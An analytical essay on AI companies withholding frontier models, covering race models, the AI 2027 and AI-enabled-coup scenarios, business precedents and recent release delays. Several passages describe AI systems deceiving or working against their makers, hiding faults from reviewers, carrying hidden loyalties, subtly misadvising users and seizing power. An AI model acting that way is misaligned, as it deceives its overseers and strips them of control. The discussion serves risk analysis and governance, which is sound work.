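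The published gaps are probably too short, for two reasons. First, developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Second, the figures count from the day a closed model went on sale, and as Raschka notes, its developer may have reached the same score earlier in private. If Anthropic had used its matching model internally for three months before releasing it, its lead over Kimi would have been about six months instead of three.

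A gap of this length limits what a monopolist could charge. Customers can use a model a few months older and pay only for the computers to run it, so they will pay the leader extra only for the improvement. For some jobs the older model is good enough. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used published repairs to work out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser before the repairs had reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A company half a year ahead would not have had that ability to itself. But if only the newest model can do some task, customers have no substitute until competitors catch up, and three months of sole access might be worth a great deal.

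### What rivals do when they see a gap

Rivals can also respond to a lead by taking more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The more hostile the teams are, the less they value a rival's safe success, and fully hostile teams value it at 0.

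If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival in capability chooses a safety level of 0.3, because with any more caution it would lose to a rival that took no precautions. If the teams are half as hostile, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, because the rival now gets something from the leader's success and has less reason to take risks.

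Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. Suppose two fully hostile teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and no disaster happens. If each knows only its own, the probability of disaster is 33%. If each knows both capabilities, it rises to 42%, because teams that can see they are close together cut their precautions to almost nothing. This is a reason for some secrecy, since a company that publishes its test results may show its rivals that the race is close and so push everyone to hurry.

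The argument for secrecy has limits even within the model. Companies test their own systems, so they cannot return to a state in which nobody knows any team's capability. They can choose only whether to share what they know, and the effect of sharing depends on the model's parameters. If the teams are half as hostile and their capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the probability of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. Openness helps in this case because a leader that can see it is well ahead stops guarding against a rival that might be just behind. The model also assumes that teams know the rules and the odds, whereas companies that hide their progress may cause rivals to overestimate it.

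Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman do not explain why anyone invests in the race. Their own model, written for the research organisation RAND, is about two countries rather than companies. Each country chooses to work at a normal pace or at a faster pace with less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If either chooses the faster pace, both lose c because of the added danger. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one chooses the faster pace, the slower one wins with probability x, which is less than half.

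A country that speeds up while the other does not gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected benefit and loses c. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so that speeding up gains 12 before subtracting c. If c is 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so both end up with 65 instead of the 70 they would have had at the normal pace. If c is 20, a country no longer gains by speeding up alone, so two countries at the normal pace have no reason to change. But each will speed up if it expects the other to, so they need a way to check on each other.

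B depends on whether a lead lasts. If the country that comes second can copy the technology quickly, B might be 80 instead of 40. The gain from speeding up then falls from 12 to 4, which no longer outweighs a loss of 5, and the dilemma disappears. So the belief that the first developer will win everything helps create the race, and good evidence that followers catch up would weaken it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the benefits and the danger. If only one country believes in a lasting monopoly, it may speed up, and the other may then have to follow.

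In the version where the countries choose again each round, restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and developing AI at a normal pace brings large benefits in the meantime. For a company, those benefits might be the profits from selling today's models safely.

Economists have also modelled the race between firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together spend more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm. Giving every firm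 more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it increases or reduces the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold.

This result favours fewer competitors, as Bostrom's analysis of openness does, but it assumes that total resources are fixed. A new AI company often brings new investors and new chips, and a merger might free money for safety or might give managers more money to spend on moving faster. The RAND result depends on how much better it is to come first than second. The result about information depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much their abilities differ.

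All three race models end when powerful AI arrives and reduce everything afterwards to a payoff. Each counts catastrophe as a loss, but the people who would live under a winner's monopoly are not among the players, so a safe AI that gave one company lasting control would count as a success. None of the models lets a leader choose whether to sell or keep its best system, or lets a follower build on what the leader sells. Cunningham and colleagues model AI that speeds up its own development and pays for its own computers, but only for a single firm or a whole economy, without rivals.

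## What a few people with exclusive access could do

Several researchers have written scenarios about what could happen after a race leaves one company with far better AI than anyone else, and only a few people can use it. A scenario can show that each step gives somebody a believable reason to take the next one, but not how likely the whole scenario is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%. Its ending could be more likely than that, because other scenarios may lead to it too.

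In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the best-known of these scenarios, says that vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but that a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine even if it is improbable. Working through the details can also expose flaws in a plan. Lifland's colleagues call this practice "scenario scrutiny" in a Lawfare podcast.

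### Who would know about the system

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against secrecy in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and sees a good chance that a company will build one before 2030. He guesses, without giving data, that companies typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep it secret for longer, for the commercial and political reasons already described, while the system automates their research. This would be easier than in past secret projects because the AI would do much of the work and fewer employees would need to know. He grants that a system that had to learn from millions of customers would be hard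 to hide.

Under these conditions, a few dozen people would be responsible for making the AI trustworthy and for checking whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and selected officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. This group would also decide whether the security team could use the AI to identify employees who might leak, and whose orders the AI should follow if the company and the government disagreed. If the researchers proposed retraining the system so that people could follow its reasoning, the same group would decide whether that was worth the delay.

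Kokotajlo thinks this would most likely end with a system that has goals its makers did not intend, while the people in charge believe it is safe. Some faults in an AI are easy to find and repair, but others lead the AI to stop people from noticing them. A single fault of this kind could cause a catastrophe if the company has given the system wide powers, and more reviewers would have a better chance of catching it. He also gives rough probabilities for different kinds of failure, but their labels do not match his list and they add up to 95%, so they are a poor guide to the size of the risk.

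If the system did what its owners wanted, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. They could ask it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a smaller temptation, in which executives who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up control, and ask the AI how to avoid one.

He expects the executives to tell the White House about the project even if they mean harm. An employee who exposes the project may persuade the president to shut it down if he knows nothing about it, but he will probably regard the employee as a traitor if the executives have already asked him to help protect a dangerous technology from China. The White House could then tighten security and discredit the leak, and the rest of the government probably couldn't stop the project without the president's approval. The president would lack the expertise to check the company's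 safety claims and would hesitate to bring in outside experts, since any of them might leak.

Telling one part of the government about a project could therefore protect it from all the others. This argument depends on the president seeing the company as a partner. A president who saw the company as a competitor for power might take it over instead.

### How secrecy works in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, turns these ideas into a month-by-month story. It assumes that a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. Safety researchers had warned that automated research inside a company could move too fast for anyone to keep up. In the notes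 to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that OpenBrain uses this same danger as a reason not to inform the public.

AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that in January 2027 has a model, Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress. OpenBrain cites safety as its reason for not releasing the model, but mainly wants to use it for research. About 200 people at the company and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, as do Chinese spies. Only ten of the 200 work on giving the AI the right goals. OpenBrain briefs the executive branch because nobody else could stop the company in time. Congress and the courts are too slow, divided and poorly informed. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the British government's AI institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so it tells the institute nothing. The company then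 uses new security checks to push out some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they would talk.

A project this large would be hard to hide completely, but even a few months of secrecy could matter. In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February, and in October a whistleblower tells *The New York Times* that the company's latest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. By then, secrecy has kept Congress, allied governments and the public uninformed for months. In June, OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI. Its overall progress is about five times as fast, because its supply of chips grows at the normal rate. At that speed, a secret that lasts three months conceals 15 months of ordinary progress. Even an accurate account of the company's position from the spring would badly mislead a legislator in the summer.

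Competition leads OpenBrain to reveal some of its progress earlier. In July, other American companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and selling Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than its internal model and ten times cheaper to run. Because OpenBrain keeps the better model to itself, the public has a poor idea of what the company can do.

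After the October leak, Congress issues subpoenas and the White House creates an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it brings in outside researchers and returns to a design whose reasoning people can read.

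In this second ending, a very small group of humans stays in control. The committee now has between ten and 20 members, including the president, and the AI Futures Project describes this as "giving them power over the fate of humanity". Some people who could train the AI to be secretly loyal to themselves consider doing so. They hold back because their accomplices or the AI might betray them, and because a system with readable reasoning would have trouble hiding its loyalty. The committee then requires all its members to approve changes to the AI's instructions, and lets every member read the records of how the others use it. As an election approaches, the AI could be the world's best campaign adviser. The committee gives both major parties equal access to it, partly on principle and partly because somebody might expose any other arrangement. The outcome in this scenario therefore depends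 on whether the committee's members watch one another, since voters cannot see the records or remove most of the people who keep them.

The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. It does not include the rules or outcomes of the exercises, so readers cannot tell how often players in the company's position tried to keep the secret or abused it. The exercises may have made the story more realistic, but readers cannot treat them as a test of it.

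AI 2027 can be partly checked against events. It forecast that the leading company would earn $35 billion in 2026, which was too cautious, since Anthropic earned about half that in the third quarter alone. The assumption that matters most here is that one company would be clearly ahead. The evidence so far goes against it, since Anthropic and OpenAI were level on a leading index that autumn. Most of the steps that involve secrecy come in 2027, and AI 2027 says its forecast for that year is much less certain. It says progress could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story, and its authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

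### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains why a small group might succeed in seizing power. Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep communications running, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their work removes this limit, because a leader could use systems that follow instructions in place of people who might refuse. Exclusive access removes a second limit, which is resistance from opponents with AI of similar quality, who could uncover a plot or defend their computer networks. Opponents without such AI might not even understand what was happening.

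An appendix to *AI 2027* describes two ways to gain this kind of control. A few insiders could give the AI a hidden loyalty, which it would pass on to the models it helps build. Or a chief executive or president could openly claim the right to command it and use that position to install loyal successors. The second may not be illegal at first, so an AI trained to obey the law might go along with it.

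A company that has only software cannot arrest anyone or hold a building. For a military takeover, the armed forces would first have to adopt large numbers of drones and robots that run on the company's AI. *AI 2027* estimates that a tenth of America's car factories, once converted, could make about 100,000 robots a month. In its scenario, AI converts industry about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War, but the company still has to buy factories, and it does so with government backing. The physical part of such a takeover would therefore be very hard to keep secret. The takeover would also depend on the state having bought its equipment from a single supplier, and the state could test that equipment before relying on it.

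Political routes to power need much less hardware. A politician with sole access to an excellent AI strategist could form better alliances and run better campaigns than any opponent. If the opponents used the same company's products, the AI could give them subtly bad advice. The AI Futures Project says a seizure of power is "far from inevitable", and suggests training AI to follow the law, giving broad groups access to the same abilities, and allowing the most powerful uses only when many people are watching.

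People who attempt such a takeover would also run a large risk. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that they would have to trust the AI while giving up the human helpers who could have kept it under control. An AI with its own goals could then take power from them. That possibility might deter a cautious plotter, but it is a second danger for everyone else.

The argument about exclusive access is weaker when several companies have similar models. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario in which two strong competitors are one month behind OpenBrain. The protection such competitors offer depends on the pace of research. In *AI 2027*, China is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027, when China's AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 10 and OpenBrain's by 25.

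A government could also end the competition between companies. In *AI 2027* the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the more hopeful ending, the government does combine the leading American projects. OpenBrain then dominates at home largely because of a political decision, so a company could reach this position even with a narrow lead over its rivals.

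### Power that builds up without a coup

Stix and colleagues describe a slower, hypothetical route in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's newest system. They may want power from the start, or they may begin by using the system for ordinary business problems and gradually use it for personal ends. Corporate abuses usually involve subordinates who can object and documents that investigators can find, but an executive who gives the work to an AI needs fewer of both.

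Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders might notice nothing, because the company could improve its AI through better software alone. In their illustration, better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. With AI doing the research, they cut it to a ninth. The company would then make a year's progress in six months without building another data centre, so governments that watch for new chips and construction would get no warning.

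This probably overstates how well the company could hide. A company that moves many chips from serving customers to research would lose sales, and investors would see the drop if it publishes quarterly accounts. But they would not know the reason, and a company whose revenue was still growing might move a modest share of its chips without anyone noticing.

The power could be economic at first. A company with millions of AI workers could enter one industry after another and undercut firms that employ people. Regulators would still work at human speed, and unions would have little leverage over a company that needs few employees. Stix and colleagues also think a company could gain political power without seeking it. If a government came to rely on one company's AI for intelligence analysis and strategic advice, the people who controlled the AI would influence its decisions, and officials might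 be unable to do without it. The company would have to supply its AI to the state for this to happen, so the dependence would be visible even if the company kept its best model secret. A government could reduce the danger by buying from several suppliers while several exist.

### What disclosure could change

Kokotajlo used to share Bostrom's worry that openness would intensify the race, but in his 2025 essay he explains why he changed his mind. He now thinks that competitors will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will learn what is happening through espionage. He had also treated openness as a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, when a company could reveal what its AI can do and still keep the weights from terrorists. He had hoped that good people would build advanced AI first, but he now expects the situation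 to be so chaotic that even they would be tempted to abuse their power. He believes there is an alternative in which no group ever has that much power.

One proposal begins with chief executives saying publicly that training AGI in secret may be impossible, that it would be unsafe and unethical if it is possible, and that they will not do it. Companies would then commit to specific disclosures, or governments would require them. Once a model reached a set score on certain tests, its developer would publish the best results of its internal systems. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and invite comments. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

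Kokotajlo estimates that letting outsiders see what the project was doing would put between ten and 1,000 times as much brainpower on the safety problem. He admits that the same few people would still make the decisions. Outsiders would have no new power to stop the project, although a legislature that knew about the danger could act on it.

The main drawback is that competitors would learn more too. Kokotajlo replies that foreign adversaries will know most of it anyway, but this does not apply to other American companies, which probably spy less well than a foreign intelligence service. They would learn which abilities were achievable, and some of the 10,000 researchers might help them with distillation. Monitoring would make this harder but would not prevent it. Kokotajlo is less confident in these particular measures than in his account of the problem.

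Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that by July 2026 his organisation, the AI Futures Project, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as well as forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In the economists' model of competing firms, more participants made the race more dangerous, so the delay would have to apply to all of them.

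## How companies outside AI have protected an invention

The scenarios assume that a company will want to keep its best AI to itself and will manage to for at least a few months. Other industries offer some evidence on both points, because any company with a valuable invention has to stop rivals from copying it. A patent lets a company exclude others from using its invention for a limited time, but the company must publish how the invention works. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but it doesn't protect against a rival who works it out independently. A company can also rely on its lead, releasing its next version by the time imitators have copied the last one.

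### What research managers report

In 1994, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed the managers of industrial research laboratories in American manufacturing, and 1,478 laboratories replied. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, 2000) reports the results. Each manager estimated how often each method had effectively protected the company's competitive advantage, as a share of the laboratory's innovations over the previous three years. They answered separately for products, which a company sells, and for processes, which it uses to make them.

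| Method | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Manufacturing facilities and know-how | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

The managers rated secrecy as equally effective for products and processes, even though a rival can buy a product and take it apart, while a process stays inside the factory. Secrecy ranks first for processes only because every other method works less well for them than for products. Lead time loses the most effectiveness, probably because being first to sell a product wins customers and a reputation, while being first to use a cheaper process wins neither directly. Patents are also weaker for processes because the owner can rarely see what a competitor does in its own plant.

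An AI model resembles a process if the company only uses it internally, and a product if the company sells it. A model sold over the internet falls between the two, since customers can't examine its inner workings but can still distil it by training another model on its outputs. If the pattern holds for AI, withholding a model leaves the company more dependent on secrecy without making secrecy more reliable, because the company loses some other protections, such as customers who are used to the service.

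The survey is old, covers only manufacturers, and records managers' opinions rather than how long their secrets lasted. Managers considered secrecy effective for only about half of their innovations. Even these figures might overstate how well secrecy protects a typical invention, because managers choose what to keep secret and presumably pick the things that are easiest to hide.

Companies also rated secrecy above patents in more recent official surveys. NCSES, the US government's centre for science and engineering statistics, surveys companies that carry out or pay for research. According to its *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, 45.5% called trade secrets very important in 2022, and 28.1% said the same of utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers how an invention works. Those shares were down from 51.7% and 31.3% in 2018. Among software publishers,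 the closest category to AI companies, 45.0% called trade secrets very important and only 16.2% said the same of patents. Among the largest companies, with at least 25,000 employees, 66.7% called trade secrets very important and 58.3% patents.

The official survey does not separate products from processes or cover lead time, so it can't confirm the more interesting part of the Carnegie Mellon results. A patent also doesn't always mean a company has chosen openness. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) lists other motives for patenting, such as blocking rivals, bargaining with them and impressing investors, and a company can patent one part of an invention while hiding another.

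Most companies that value trade secrets hide how they make a product but sell it to anyone who will pay. Withholding the product too is much rarer. The best-known example comes from finance, where NCSES found the strongest preference for secrecy. In finance and insurance, 80.4% of companies called trade secrets very important, while 5.9% said the same of patents.

### Renaissance Technologies

Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, uses statistical models to find small, short-lived patterns in market prices. Its Medallion fund began trading in 1988, closed to new outside investors in 1993 and bought out the remaining ones in 2005. Since then the fund has managed money only for people connected with the firm, mainly current and former employees. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman, in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts the fund's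 average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after.

The firm held the fund to about $10 billion in its later years by paying out profits instead of reinvesting them. At 66% a year, $10 billion would have grown to about $1.6 trillion in a decade, but the owners took the money out because buying a share pushes up its price, which limits how much a fund can profitably invest. Suppose a share is about to rise by 0.5%, and each $1 billion that traders put in raises the average price they pay by 0.05%. A fund that invests $5 billion makes 0.25%, or $12.5 million. If it invests $8 billion, it makes $8 million, and if it invests $10 billion, it makes nothing.

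A rival that copies a trading pattern reduces the profit from it, just as investing too much money in it does. If a rival discovers the pattern and invests $5 billion alongside the fund's own $5 billion, neither of them earns anything. Renaissance therefore had good reason to conceal its methods from everyone. Its investors saw the fund's returns but not its trades, so the need for secrecy does not explain why Renaissance removed them. It removed them because the fund had a limited amount of profit to share. In the early years the staff did not have enough money to exploit every pattern they found, so outsiders supplied the rest in return for the profits left after high fees. Once the staff were rich enough to fill the fund themselves, any outside money took the place of their own.

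AI companies have a reason for withholding that Renaissance did not have, because customers can learn something about a model by using it. But most uses of a model do not make it less valuable to other customers. If a law firm has a contract translated, for example, translation is just as valuable to the next customer. The exceptions are uses in which customers compete for the same prize, such as trading, searching for flaws in software that someone else is trying to repair, or racing to build the next model. In those cases, a company has the same reason as Renaissance to keep the ability to itself.

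Medallion is therefore the best precedent for Ethan Mollick's prediction that the first superhuman AI would be used secretly to trade in the markets, but it also suggests that such trading might earn little compared with an AI company's costs. A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, which is an extraordinary profit for a firm with a few hundred employees but would cover only about five weeks of Anthropic's operating expenses at their third-quarter 2026 rate. A better system might find many more patterns in many more markets, but the same limit would apply to each. Renaissance could do without outsiders because its research cost little compared with its profits, which is not true of any leading AI company today.

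Renaissance shows that a small group can keep a valuable method private for decades. Its staff had an unusual incentive to stay and keep quiet, because they shared in a fund that nobody else could join. The firm also never hid that the fund existed or that it did well. It had little reason to fear that the state would seize its models, because they did only one thing and the people on the losing side of its trades lost only money. A general-purpose AI that could also break into computer networks would attract far more government interest.

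Since 2005 Renaissance has also run separate funds for outsiders, which hold investments for longer and have earned much less than Medallion. The firm sells one product and keeps a better one for its own people, as an AI company could do with its newest model. Renaissance's outside clients cannot tell how much better off they would be with Medallion's methods.

### Bell Labs and the transistor

The telephone company AT&T held a much broader set of inventions and eventually shared them. In 1947 its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor, a small device that amplifies or switches an electric current. The transistor replaced the vacuum tube and made modern computers possible. AT&T was already a monopoly. It controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance calls in the United States, and its local companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. In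 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three competing companies. The government accused AT&T and its companies, known as the Bell System, of shutting out competitors, partly by refusing to license their patents.

AT&T began licensing the transistor in 1952, while the suit was still pending, and held symposia to teach other companies about it. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that use of the transistor then spread dramatically, and that the teaching and the licences were both important. A later cut in royalties brought no further increase. The transistor therefore spread before any court required AT&T to share it, although the company was trying to avoid a break-up and had good reason to look generous.

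The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T had to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and its future patents at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. But it kept Western Electric. The Department of Defense had lobbied hard for this because it depended on Bell Labs for military research, and the Attorney General had invited AT&T to propose concessions "with no real injury" to itself. In early 1954, as the outline of a settlement emerged, AT&T's shares gained about 11% more than the market's movements would have predicted, so investors evidently thought the settlement was good for the company. AT&T's usefulness to the military protected its monopoly from the government's own lawyers, and an AI company that the armed forces relied on might hope for similar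 help.

The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of those in force in the United States. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured what other inventors did with them. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, even if their owner no longer charges for them, so citations give a rough count of later inventions. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, they compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and technical field that received the same number of citations before 1949. They used only patents that predated the lawsuit, since AT&T might have changed what it patented once the government sued. This left 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others.

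Citations to the two groups of patents moved closely together from 1949 to 1954. In 1955, when the likely terms were already known, other companies began to cite the Bell patents more often. The difference between the groups disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over five years, the Bell patents received 17% (about 1,000) more citations than they otherwise would have. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and large, established companies by only about 6%. Watzinger and colleagues suggest that small companies had found it harder to negotiate licences, for which AT&T had charged 1% to 6% of the sales price.

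These numbers are approximate, partly because patent examiners add some of the citations. The effect of freeing a patent also varies considerably between technologies. Watzinger and colleagues mention one earlier study that found no effect on later research for gene patents, and another that found a 50% increase after courts struck patents down. In the final version of their paper, they keep their main conclusion, reporting a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

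The government had set out to open the telecommunications industry to competition. Anyone could now use AT&T's patents to build a better telephone, but AT&T's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. An inventor with free access to the technology still had nobody to sell to. The new inventions appeared in other industries, where AT&T had no such control over customers.

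A government that forced an AI company to share its methods could meet the same obstacle. Rivals who received the leader's algorithms but could not get enough chips might be no better off than companies whose telephones AT&T would not connect to its network. Forced sharing would probably have a larger effect in fields where the AI company did not compete and where its customers could run the technology themselves.

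The transistor, like AI, has many different uses. AT&T could not pursue every use of what it knew. About 58% of the patents it had to license were mainly useful outside telecommunications, and a government investigation in the 1930s had found that it used fewer than half of the patents it owned or controlled. AT&T also lost researchers from Bell Labs, such as William Shockley, who left to start their own companies. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, linked the growth of Silicon Valley both to these departures and to Bell Labs' liberal licensing.

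The legal remedy would be harder to repeat, though. AT&T had already published its inventions to patent them, so the decree gave other companies permission to use what they could already read about. An AI company that relies on trade secrets has published much less, so a court would have to make it reveal its methods or hand over its models. If the symposia are a guide, its engineers might also have to explain them.

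AT&T could also afford to share its inventions. It was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits depended on its investment, and Watzinger and colleagues think this is probably why its inventors cut back only a little after the decree. An AI company that had to give away its best model might lose the sales that pay for its computers, and investors might hesitate to finance its next model.

Sharing an advanced AI model also carries different risks from licensing the transistor. A company that licensed the transistor still needed a factory, skilled staff and time before it could make anything with it, and carelessness was likely to result in faulty radios. A company or criminal group that obtained an advanced AI model's weights could start using the model as soon as it had enough chips, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

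## What AI companies have done with models before release

Since at least 2019, AI companies have had to decide when to release their models. Their choices test the commercial argument for withholding more directly than the history of the transistor does. The table lists seven well-documented delays. Most of the dates come from the companies, which sometimes disclosed them long after the event.

| Model | Existed by | Became public | Access for outsiders | Reason the company gave |
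|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | February 2019 | Small version at once, full model in November 2019 | Fake news and spam |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | Early 2023 | March 2023, after a private trial | Safety research; reluctance to push the field forward |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | Safety work |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Late 2022 | March 2024 | A few partners | Impersonation |
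| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February 2026 | March 2026 (leak), April 2026 (announcement) | Selected organisations | Cyberattacks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | September 2026 | None; OpenAI shelved it | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | October 2026 | Selected users at first | Google's general policy is to release in stages |

### The early cases

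GPT-2 was a program that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. When it released the full model nine months later, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published a copy. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thinks the caution was reasonable even though GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, because OpenAI did not know what the model could do. Competition explains little of the delay, since OpenAI had no product to protect and described its method in a paper.

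Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to offer Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. A company that wanted sole use of a superior model would also keep it while it had no equal and sell it once rivals caught up. But the delay probably did Anthropic a great deal of harm, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and won the public's attention.

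OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, after what it described as six months of safety work. In between, it launched ChatGPT with an older model, so for more than three months ChatGPT was well behind the model OpenAI had in-house. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also ran GPT-4 in its Bing search engine for about five weeks before either company said so.

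Voice Engine imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its products, but did not announce it until March 2024. It offered the cloning feature to a few partners but had not released it publicly a year later. Other companies had been selling voice cloning since 2023, so holding it back did little to keep the technology from criminals and gave OpenAI no lead. The company may mainly have wanted to avoid being linked to fraud.

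### Claude Mythos

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company on February 24, 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had been worried enough to spend 24 hours checking the model for dangerous behaviour before giving it to staff, which it had never done before. Without human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale, largely because of these abilities. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity.

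For the first month, the public did not know that Mythos existed. The most capable model in Anthropic's latest Risk Report, its regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, was the older Claude Opus 4.6. On March 26, a draft blog post about Mythos leaked, according to AIML API's *Claude Mythos*, and Anthropic confirmed to reporters that it was developing the model. The draft shows that Anthropic evidently meant to announce Mythos anyway, so the leak may have brought the news forward by only 12 days.

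The programme for outside users, Project Glasswing, had 12 founding members, including Anthropic. WaveSpeedAI lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them, all of which build their own AI models. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that its "eventual goal" was to let customers use models of this class safely and at scale. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had received the preview by June.

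On June 9 Anthropic began selling two versions of a model of the same class, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable 5, but its safeguards pass questions on some topics to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admits that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic used the same arrangement in September for the models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), with a version of Mythos for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI also limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users.

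This arrangement lets a company block a few dangerous uses of a model and keep most of its commercial value. The company then has less reason to withhold the whole model on safety grounds, so a long refusal to sell would need more explanation now than it did in April. This argument applies only if the safeguards work, and only to dangers that come from customers, not to a model that misbehaves on its own.

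OpenAI had that second kind of problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, planned for release in October, because it fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

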